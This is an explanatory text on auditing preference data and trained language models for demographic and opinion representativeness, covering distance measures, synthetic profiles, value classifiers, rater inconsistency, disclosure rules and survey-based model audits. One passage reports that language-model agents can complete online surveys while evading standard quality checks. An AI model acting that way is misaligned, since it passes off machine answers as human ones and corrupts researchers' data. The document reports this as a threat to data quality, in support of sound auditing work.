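Using other groups' answers helps only in some cases. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, point out that sharing one correction across groups biases the results if the generator's errors differ between them. They use other groups to learn how predictions relate to human answers, adjust the predictions accordingly, and then correct them with each group's own answers. They prove that in large samples this beats tuned PPI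 only if the relationship is curved, because tuned PPI already does any shifting or rescaling the predictions need. Without human answers from a group, none of these methods can check or correct the estimate for that group.

Correcting an average also leaves the errors in the data behind it. If a synthetic dataset shows 35% support and the corrected estimate is 50%, the developer knows that too few pairs favour the faith reply, but not which ones to change. Anyone who reuses the dataset for another purpose gets the original errors. Debiased DPO corrects the loss instead of editing individual pairs, but what the model learns about Kenyans still depends on whether any Kenyans labelled the human pairs.

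## Auditing the people and views in a dataset

Before training a model on a dataset, a developer can check whether any Kenyans labelled it. An audit starts by naming the target population, because every later figure is a comparison with it. The auditor then compares the mix of people and the views within each group, checks that the answers are real, and publishes the methods with the results.

"Humanity" is too vague a target population. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, tells pollsters to state the rules that define their population, including location, age and period. "Adults living in Brazil in 2026" meets that standard, and auditors can compare a dataset with official counts of that group. "Our users" meets it only if the developer knows who they are.

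### How far the mix of people is off

Total variation distance puts the gap between two populations into one number. If $p_c$ is the share of cell $c$ in the target population and $q_c$ its share in the data, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - p_c|$$

In the pool of 1,000 raters, one group has 5% of the places instead of 30%, and everyone else has 95% instead of 70%. The distance is half of 25 + 25, or 25 percentage points. No combination of cells can have a share of the pool that differs from its share of the population by more than this. The distance also limits composition error on a yes-or-no question, provided the people in each cell answer as their counterparts in the population would. The error in this pool was 10 points because the two groups' support differed by 40 points. It would have reached 25 only if their support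 had differed by 100.

The measure detects wrong combinations as well as wrong totals. In the raking example with 100 raters, raking made the totals for age and for education match the population almost exactly, but the distance across the four combinations of age and education was still 13.4 points, down from 30.

The limit of 1.81 points that Song and Hong reported for Nvidia's million synthetic Koreans is a total variation distance across 204 cells, measured against the resident register for April 2026. The same profiles were only 0.56 points from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals, and 1.42 points from the census count that included foreign residents.

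The register's date mattered as much as the definition. Across 19 monthly registers from April 2023 to April 2026, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points. Raking the profiles to each month's totals narrowed the range to between 0.67 and 0.94, about a fifth as wide. The profiles seemed to have too few people over 70 in and around Seoul when compared with the April 2026 register, but that shortage nearly vanished when they were compared with the January 2025 register. The population had aged between those dates, so an auditor who used only the later register might have blamed the generator for the shortage.

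Auditors also need to compare the distance with what chance would produce. Song and Hong drew a million records at random from the official distribution and got an average distance of 0.51 points, so 0.56 is close to the lowest distance anyone could expect. Chance matters far more in a pool of raters, because the distance it produces is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people, spread over the same 204 cells, would show a distance of roughly 16 points. An auditor of a small dataset should use a few broad cells, or simulate random samples of the same size and compare the dataset's distance with theirs.

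### Right totals, wrong combinations

Sex, age and province were the easy part of the Korean data. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited the same million profiles on other attributes. Nvidia's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a person's occupation independently. Bae took that statement as a guide to where the profiles were likely to go wrong and compared those combinations with Korean statistics:

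| | Synthetic profiles | Reference figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Young men on active military duty | 1.1% (ages 19 to 25) | 26% to 29% (ages 19 to 22) |

The last row shows the clearest failure. South Korea conscripts young men, but the synthetic men were most likely to be serving in the military between the ages of 31 and 35. The profiles were more realistic where Nvidia had not assumed that variables were independent. First names fit people's birth years, and marital status by sex was within 3 points of official figures.

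The other rows have caveats. The reference for graduates covers people who had recently finished four-year degrees, though restricting the profiles to ages 23 to 26 did not close the gaps. The result for sex and occupation depends on how one sorts 2,120 job titles into official categories. The link between sex and occupation was 58% as strong as in the official figures with automatic sorting, and 71% to 73% as strong with hand-checked sorting. Bae had set the threshold for failure at 70%, so the profiles fail only with automatic sorting, but the link is weaker than in the official figures either way. Nvidia's profiles for other countries varied in accuracy. Women made up about half of the synthetic construction labourers in the United States, compared with about 4% of real ones, while none of the French occupations fell outside Bae's limits on labour-force figures.

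A developer who uses these profiles to write preference pairs for Korean machine operators will give women three times their real share of the group. To correct this, the developer would have to weight on sex and occupation combined, which requires official figures for that combination. Raking to the separate totals for sex and occupation wouldn't correct it.

Nobody can check every combination. For synthetic profiles, a sensible place to start is the documented independence assumptions, which Bae could use only because Nvidia had published them. For human raters, the combinations to check first are probably those most closely tied to the relevant views, such as age by religion if the prompts concern grief.

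### Comparing views within a group

On the platform with the secular pensioners, checking raters' ages would show that there were too few older people, but not that those who joined were unusually secular. The most direct test is to ask raters a few questions from a good national survey and compare their answers, group by group, with the survey's. If 70% of the country's over-50s call themselves religious but only 50% of the raters over 50 do, the auditor has found the problem without looking at any preference pairs. With 50 raters in a group, though, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the test will only detect large gaps.

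Many datasets are finished and their raters can't be contacted, so the auditor has to infer values from the text and the raters' choices.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to identify the values expressed in a dataset. They drew up seven categories from the philosophical literature, ranging from information seeking to justice and rights, and five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset by hand. When all five labelled the same 200 texts, their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). The team trained a small language model on the labels and ran it on three full datasets. People checked 500 of the model's labels and judged 84% to be correct.

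Knowledge and information seeking dominated all three datasets, and justice and rights came last, at 1.76% of the Anthropic texts and 0.04% of one of the others. More striking is how little the preferred and rejected texts differed:

| Anthropic dataset | Preferred texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

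Taken at face value, these figures mean that the dataset can hardly teach a model to favour one of these values over another, which would fit the finding in *Value Drifts* that ordinary preference pairs rarely differ in values. But part of the similarity may come from the method. Each text includes the user's question, and the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, so in longer conversations it may have read little besides the shared opening. The categories also describe what a conversation is about more than which side it takes. For example, a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge. An auditor could not use any of the seven categories to determine whether religious raters' preferences prevailed.

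### Learning the differences from the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed categories. It separates what a dataset can measure, which depends on how the replies in each pair differ, from what its raters preferred.

The method converts each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

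Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset had explained their choices. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The datasets differed greatly. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the replies in PRISM differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would engage with a topic such as abortion. In Community Alignment, whose creators had asked one model for varied replies, the replies differed in content, such as whether they brought up social justice. An auditor can learn much about people's values only from differences in content.

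Preferences also conflicted between datasets. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In Anthropic's dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets would be combining opposite preferences about refusal, and no weighting by age or country would reveal the conflict.

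### Errors in the labels

A label can correctly describe how preferred and rejected replies differ but still mislead readers about why raters chose as they did. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves on the left or in the centre, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel may dislike a lecture on carbon emissions but still support protecting the environment. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the general problem: two options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference decided the choice.

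Ordinary misclassification distorts the results too. Suppose a value is present in a share $s$ of replies, and a classifier detects it with probability $a$ when it is there and reports it with probability $b$ when it isn't. The share it reports is

$$a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

With a true-positive rate $a$ of 90% and a false-positive rate $b$ of 3%, a value present in 2% of replies appears to be present in 4.7%. False positives therefore distort estimates most for rare values, which include most minority views. Differences between groups are multiplied by $a - b$, so a 40-point gap appears as about 35 points.

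Labeling errors distort an audit more when they are more common for one group than another. Suppose half the replies chosen by English speakers and half of those chosen by Portuguese speakers are religious, but the classifier catches 90% of the English ones and 60% of the Portuguese ones. The auditor then sees 45% and 30%, and reports a difference that doesn't exist. Obi and colleagues' classifier was also less accurate for some values than others. It scored 0.88 for justice and rights but 0.63 for empathy, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1.

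Movva and colleagues' safeguard is fairly weak. They kept a description if the labels a second language model assigned using it correlated significantly with the feature across 300 pairs. With 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. They advise treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the pairs. For an audit, it is better to have people label a random sample from each group and add the average error back, as a developer would when correcting synthetic answers.

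### Raters who contradict themselves

The audit so far assumes that each recorded choice reflects somebody's opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by looking for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 in PRISM, and in 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.

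The researchers sorted 44 contradictory scores for identical material by likely cause. They attributed 25 to a lack of any real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on the person's mood.

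They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

If inconsistent raters were merely guessing, they would pull every result toward the middle. When a share $u$ of raters choose between two replies by coin toss and the rest have a true support of $\mu$, the recorded support is

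$$(1-u)\,\mu + \frac{u}{2}$$

If 20% of raters answer by coin toss, 70% support becomes 66%, and a 40-point difference between groups becomes 32 points. In PluriHarms, however, the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. They rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, so removing them made the dataset stricter.

The stricter verdicts may not be better. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room for inconsistency, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Some close verdicts would also have changed no matter which raters the researchers had dropped. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

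Removing inconsistent raters should not systematically strip out one demographic group, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. But it shrinks every group, and dropping half of a group of 50 widens its margin of error from 14 points to 20. Filtering can also remove a viewpoint, as the shift toward severity shows. An auditor should therefore report results with and without the removed raters, and the developer should recompute the survey weights after filtering.

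Repeating items during collection costs less than trying to find contradictions later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. By their estimate, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project in which five people rate 2,000 items each. But they also want 15 to 20 repeats per person. For raters who judge only 40 pairs, about the average in the PRISM data that Sana and colleagues used, that would add 40% to 50% to the work. When many raters each do a little, it is practical to measure the consistency of the whole group, but not of each person.

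Consistent answers may still be invalid. One person may read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and each may apply that reading every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences.

### Answers that a chatbot wrote

A chatbot filling in for a rater might pass a consistency check more easily than a person would. The abstract of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* notes that language-model agents can complete surveys while evading standard quality checks, but it distinguishes this ability from how often people use such agents.

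So far, the measured rate of AI-written survey responses is low on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a person had probably not written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did, or around 64, which is more than at the other 12 companies combined. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) names that company as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

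Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants, funded the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in a reassuring result about platforms like its own. The tool detected AI use in written answers, but much preference data consists of clicks on the better of two replies, which leave no text to examine.

People remain a larger source of bad data than bots, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. It reports on two studies that traced most problems to poor research methods or to fraudulent participants from countries where English is not the main language, though it calls AI agents an emerging threat. Such fraud matters especially for weighting, because people who misstate where they live or who they are may claim to belong to a group the study is short of, and the survey then gives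 their answers more weight.

Suppose chatbots answer for 8 of the 50 people in the under-represented group in the pool of 1,000 raters, the same 16% rate. With a weight of 6, those 8 count as 48 people. If the chatbots choose the faith reply 20% of the time and the real members choose it 80% of the time, the group's recorded support falls from 80% to about 70%, and the weighted figure for the whole population falls from 52% to 49%. An auditor should therefore check the most heavily weighted raters first.

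Detection can't settle every case. *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that the longer-term problem is real people who delegate their opinions to AI. If a rater asks a chatbot which reply is better and then selects that reply, the rater and their demographics are real, but the dataset records the chatbot's preference. The auditor would then mistake a model's default views for the views of the rater's group.

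### What to disclose

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if the developer publishes enough about the data. Nvidia names the Korean statistics agency as a source for its profiles but not the tables, dates or population definitions it used, so Song and Hong had to try several. Song and Hong ask providers to disclose all of these, and to explain how profiles were allocated to combinations of attributes.

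Pollsters have the most developed rules. AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026 to cover AI. Under the new wording, research participants are human beings. Researchers must identify any AI-generated cases and should not call such data a poll or a survey. If a sample mixes people and AI-generated cases, the description must make clear that not all participants were human.

The changes draw on a report that AAPOR commissioned, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026). At minimum, it requires researchers to report what the AI did, how people checked it and how many human respondents there were. A longer list, for studies that others may want to reproduce, adds the model's version, prompts, settings, dates of use and known biases. The report does not recommend giving the number of AI respondents, because that number is often ambiguous,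 depends heavily on technical details such as batching and retries, and is little help in judging bias or data quality. Its sample wording for a synthetic study states that no margin of error can be produced.

The code binds AAPOR's members, and most AI developers have no obligation to follow it. It still provides a good template. The right-hand column adapts its main items to preference data:

| What the code asks for | Equivalent for a preference dataset |
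|---|---|
| The rules that define the population | Whose values the pairs are meant to represent |
| Whether the sample is random, volunteer, AI-generated or mixed | How raters joined, and which pairs a generator wrote or judged |
| The number of human responses from each source | Raters and pairs in each group |
| Weighting variables and the source of the population figures, or a statement that there are no weights | The same, with the date of the figures and the effective sample size |
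| Quality checks, or a statement that there were none | Repeated pairs, screening for AI, and results with and without removed raters |
| What AI did and how people validated it | The generator's version and prompts, and its errors in each group |

The code allows researchers to report a measure of precision for a volunteer sample only if they explain the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. A developer who reports that 52% of Americans prefer the faith reply, plus or minus 5 points, would have to defend the assumption that the raters think like other Americans with the same traits.

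Full disclosure conflicts with raters' privacy. An auditor who wants to compare views within groups needs each person's choices linked to traits such as age and religion, and a few such traits can identify someone. Under AAPOR's code, researchers may not release information that could identify participants unless they give permission, and should now consider what readily available AI tools could piece together. A developer could publish totals for each group and let outside auditors examine the individual records under supervision. Very small groups would still be hard to protect, because a table showing how three Muslim women over 50 voted comes close to publishing their individual answers.

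## Auditing whether the trained model reflects the target population

A dataset can pass these checks and still produce an unrepresentative model, because the effect of survey weights can fade during training, DPO can exaggerate majorities, and the model may keep values from pretraining. An audit of the model's answers measures the combined result of the data and every stage of training. Developers can use it to compare weighting raters, generating data, and doing both on the same scale, but it can't show which stage caused an error.

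### Three meanings of "representative"

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets. Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers, including any that a significant part of the population would accept. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a specified viewpoint. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the target population gives it.

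Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the targets with a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. Each of these models hits one target and misses the other two:

| What the model does | Shows the range | Can be steered | Matches the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays out all three positions, even when asked to argue for one | Yes | No | No, because it never chooses |
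| Recommends broad expansion unless the user names another priority, then follows that | No | Yes | No, 100/0/0 |
| Picks one position at random in the ratio 50/30/20 and ignores the user's priorities | No, each user sees one view | No | Yes |

A single score can hide failures within a target population. Models that answer 70/20/10 and 60/40/0 are both 20 points from the residents' 50/30/20 split by total variation distance, applied here to answers instead of people. But the second model never expresses a view that a fifth of residents hold, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately.

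Steering needs a similar check, because a model can respond to an instruction without becoming more accurate. Suppose residents with limited mobility split 20/60/20 across three answers, and their most common answer is to recommend exemptions. A model that matches the whole city is 30 points away from this group. If the model is told to answer for the group and then recommends exemptions every time, it is 40 points away.

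Survey weights and population-matched synthetic data both try to match the population's mix of views, so distributional pluralism is the natural test of whether they worked. But matching that mix isn't always the best behaviour for a chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that did so would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that showing a range of views can create false balance. The developer should therefore choose which of the three definitions of pluralism to test before running the audit, since almost any model will look representative by one of them.

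### Comparing a model with a survey

The standard test comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Their dataset, OpinionQA, pairs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys with the answers of American adults as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. They gave each question to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter. After setting refusals aside, they compared these probabilities with the weighted share of survey respondents who chose each answer.

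The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. For $N$ ordered options, let $F(k)$ be the share choosing option $k$ or an earlier one. The distance and the score for one question are

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{people}}(k)\right|, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

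and the model's overall score is the average across questions. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" does better than one that always answers "not at all". Total variation distance would treat the two models as equally wrong.

Take a question from the World Values Survey, how important religion is in a person's life, with invented figures:

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Score |
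|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% | 0.81 |
| Even guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

The model's running totals are 70%, 90% and 96%, against 40%, 70% and 90% for the population. The gaps add up to 0.56, and dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.81. An even split across the answer options would score higher.

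*Speak vs. Know* ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the answer shares stated by one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, matched their World Values Survey answers. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolia came second because Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

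Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the general population in their opinions than any of the models were. Models trained on human feedback were often less representative than those with only pretraining, and OpenAI's human-feedback models had shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

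### Where current models stand

Recent results seem to conflict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated the answers of groups in recent opinion surveys with an average total variation distance of about 6 points, and 3 to 4 points on new questions. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer as 640 personas on eight issues, and the results were 23 to 31 points from the population. GPT-6 Sol, at 31 points, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, at 30. On the four environmental questions, reweighting GPT-6 Sol's personas to match the survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely changed the results, which suggests that the error came from how the model answered as each persona rather than from the demographic mix.

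The two studies used different questions and populations, but they also asked the models to do different things. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two tasks directly on 59 Pew questions about economics. The models either estimated what share of people would choose each option, or answered in their own words as individual participants, with another model sorting the replies into the survey's options. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers in points, averaged over the general public and six groups:

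| Model | Answering as individuals | Estimating shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, pretraining only | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, finished | 45.8 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining only | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, finished | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining only | 27.4 | 22.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, finished | 42.7 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, finished | – | 14.2 |

An even guess would be 27.1 points off. When the finished open models answered as individuals, they did much worse than that and roughly doubled the differences between groups. The researchers couldn't check whether the same trade-off holds for the strongest models, because their developers don't release the pretrained versions.

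A model's estimate of public opinion can be useful for correcting data if it is good, but an auditor can't use it to determine what the model will say to users. *Speak vs. Know* found that the answer a model estimated to be most common among the public differed from the model's own most likely answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. An audit should score the answers a model gives and report its estimates of public opinion separately, if at all.

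Prompts also steer models only weakly. In tests by Kambhatla and colleagues, naming the demographic group in the prompt raised average scores by 0 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on how they collected the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a small but consistent lean toward socially approved answers in 18 models. When they told three of the models to play selfish, antisocial people, the answers still did not fall below the human average on social desirability, helpfulness or aversion to harm. The lean seems to come mainly from the later stages of training, since it was stronger in the finished version of Qwen2.5 than in the pretrained one at four of five model sizes. The lean is a defect in a survey simulation. A developer may want it in a chatbot, but should then say that the model departs from the population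 on purpose.

### What can distort the score

The order of the answer options strongly affects some models' responses. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers reversed it for half the samples. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options changed average scores by only 0.03, but one change to the prompt moved most models from disagreeing to agreeing. An auditor has to test each model because these results may not hold for others.

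Question wording and answer labels can also affect a model's survey answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared Google's PaLM with the World Values Survey and found that even changes in capitalisation or synonyms could shift the answers, so she averaged over 6 to 20 versions of each question. PaLM also favoured positive labels such as "very important" regardless of the question's topic. To correct for this, Johnson measured the preference in neutral contexts, divided each answer's probability by it and rescaled the results to sum to 100%.

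In the religion example, suppose the model's neutral preferences for the four labels are 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%. Dividing 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% by these figures and rescaling gives 46%, 33%, 13% and 9%. The score rises from 0.81 to 0.95, although the model hasn't changed.

Whether that correction is fair depends on the purpose of the audit. Johnson wanted to separate the model's associations from a habit of wording. But if the model also calls things "very important" out of habit when it talks to users, the uncorrected figure describes what it will tell them. The thesis also describes replacing the model's preference for each label with a human one taken from the survey. That would pull the model's answers toward the figures they are being tested against, so an auditor should divide out the model's preference without adding the human one.

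PaLM dates from 2022, and the preference for positive labels may not be general. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Braun in which models tended to answer "No" in English, though the questions were about legal texts. Li and colleagues used a similar correction, dividing by the answers a model gives without a persona. At half strength, the correction brought Qwen3 32B close to the human average, but at full strength it overshot on several measures.

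The method of choosing a model's answers can reverse an audit's conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a small Mistral model explain its reasoning before answering. When he sampled its answers at random, they were about as far from American opinion as one Western country's opinion is from another's, but when he took the most likely text each time, they were further from American opinion than Iranian opinion is.

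The sampled answers also combined in ways that people's answers don't, which checking one question at a time would miss. Libovický compared the correlations between all pairs of questions. Any two of the human populations differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure, but the Mistral model differed from Americans by 1.62, even though it had the closest match on individual questions.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether multiple-choice answers predict what a model says in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues left this question open. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that models are less consistent on everyday queries than on survey items, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that free-text answers changed the shape of the distribution. A model might rate religion as "rather important" but never mention faith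 to someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." An audit needs prompts like that one as well as survey questions.

### When one model writes the data and grades the result

Open-ended replies need a judge, usually another language model. If that model also wrote the training data, the audit can miss its mistakes because it repeats them when judging. Suppose 70% of Kenyans prefer the faith reply, but the generator estimates 90%. A model trained on its data gives the faith reply 90% of the time. If the generator judges how Kenyan the answers are, it will rate this model as perfect and rate a model that correctly gives the faith reply 70% of the time as 20 points off.

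Audits are rarely completely circular, but partial overlap is common. GPT-5 Mini was one of PLURAL's three generators and also scored the trained models' answers. Sana and colleagues used a constitution written by members of the public, but GPT-5.2 turned it into questions and ranked the replies. A judge from another company helps only partly, since models from different companies share many assumptions.

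Judges make ordinary errors too. Grief-Albert and colleagues' judge agreed with a human expert at a kappa of only 0.66. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that swapping the order of two items shifted the verdicts of all three models tested. Shuffling the order addresses that problem, but not a belief that the judge and generator share.

An audit is less circular when it uses data that wasn't used to train the model. PLURAL's creators, for example, trained on one survey and tested against another. The test survey should also be new to the model, which is hard to establish. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) prompted three models to recall the published results of a 2022 survey, and all three responded that they couldn't. The researchers note that the models' training data might still have included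 individual records from the survey. Such responses are also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the results.

Members of the group can judge the replies, as people from three countries did for PLURAL. They should see a random selection of prompts and say both which reply they prefer and which seems typical of their country. Some judges may have a chatbot answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), participants suspected of using language models gave significantly different answers on six of nine opinion questions, though careless clicking could also explain this.

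Holding out a group tests the most important claim for people missing from the data, which is that a method can represent them without their answers. A developer could generate data for Brazilians without using any Brazilian answers, train the model on it and then compare the model's answers with those of real Brazilians. The same test works for weighting if the developer uses data from Brazil's neighbours in place of Brazilian data. Success with Brazil wouldn't guarantee success with Kenya, which the generator may have less information about, so the held-out groups should include some that are poorly documented online. Wu and Bodhwani add that holding out questions tests a different ability from holding out groups, and that two benchmarks may draw on the same survey even if they appear independent.

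### A minimum audit

The following protocol combines these checks with Wu and Bodhwani's reporting standard. It works unchanged for both weighted and synthetic data because it tests only the trained models' behavior.

1. Before training, name the target population, the kind of pluralism to test and the smallest improvement that would matter.
2. Train models on the original data, the weighted data, the synthetic data and a combination, from the same starting point and with the same number of updates and passes. Repeat each run, drawing new panels or generating new data where the method involves chance.
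3. Test them on survey questions that neither the training data nor the generator's prompts used, and on everyday requests about the same subjects.
4. Vary the wording, reverse the options and sample dozens of answers to each question. Report how much the result moves, and give raw scores beside any corrected ones.
5. Report every group's result with its number of respondents and margin of error, and list the answers that people give but the model never does. Include the scores of an even guess, the population average applied to every group, and a fresh random sample of people. In the religion example, 100 real people would miss the true shares by about 7 points through chance alone, so no model needs to do better than that on a group of 100.
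6. Have members of the affected groups compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. If a model judges the rest, estimate its average error for each group from the human verdicts and correct for it.
7. Hold out at least one whole group from training and generation, and report how well each method served it.
8. Keep some questions private for the next audit. Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimizing their scores indiscriminately, and a developer who tunes the weights or the generator until the public questions look right has turned the audit into more training data.
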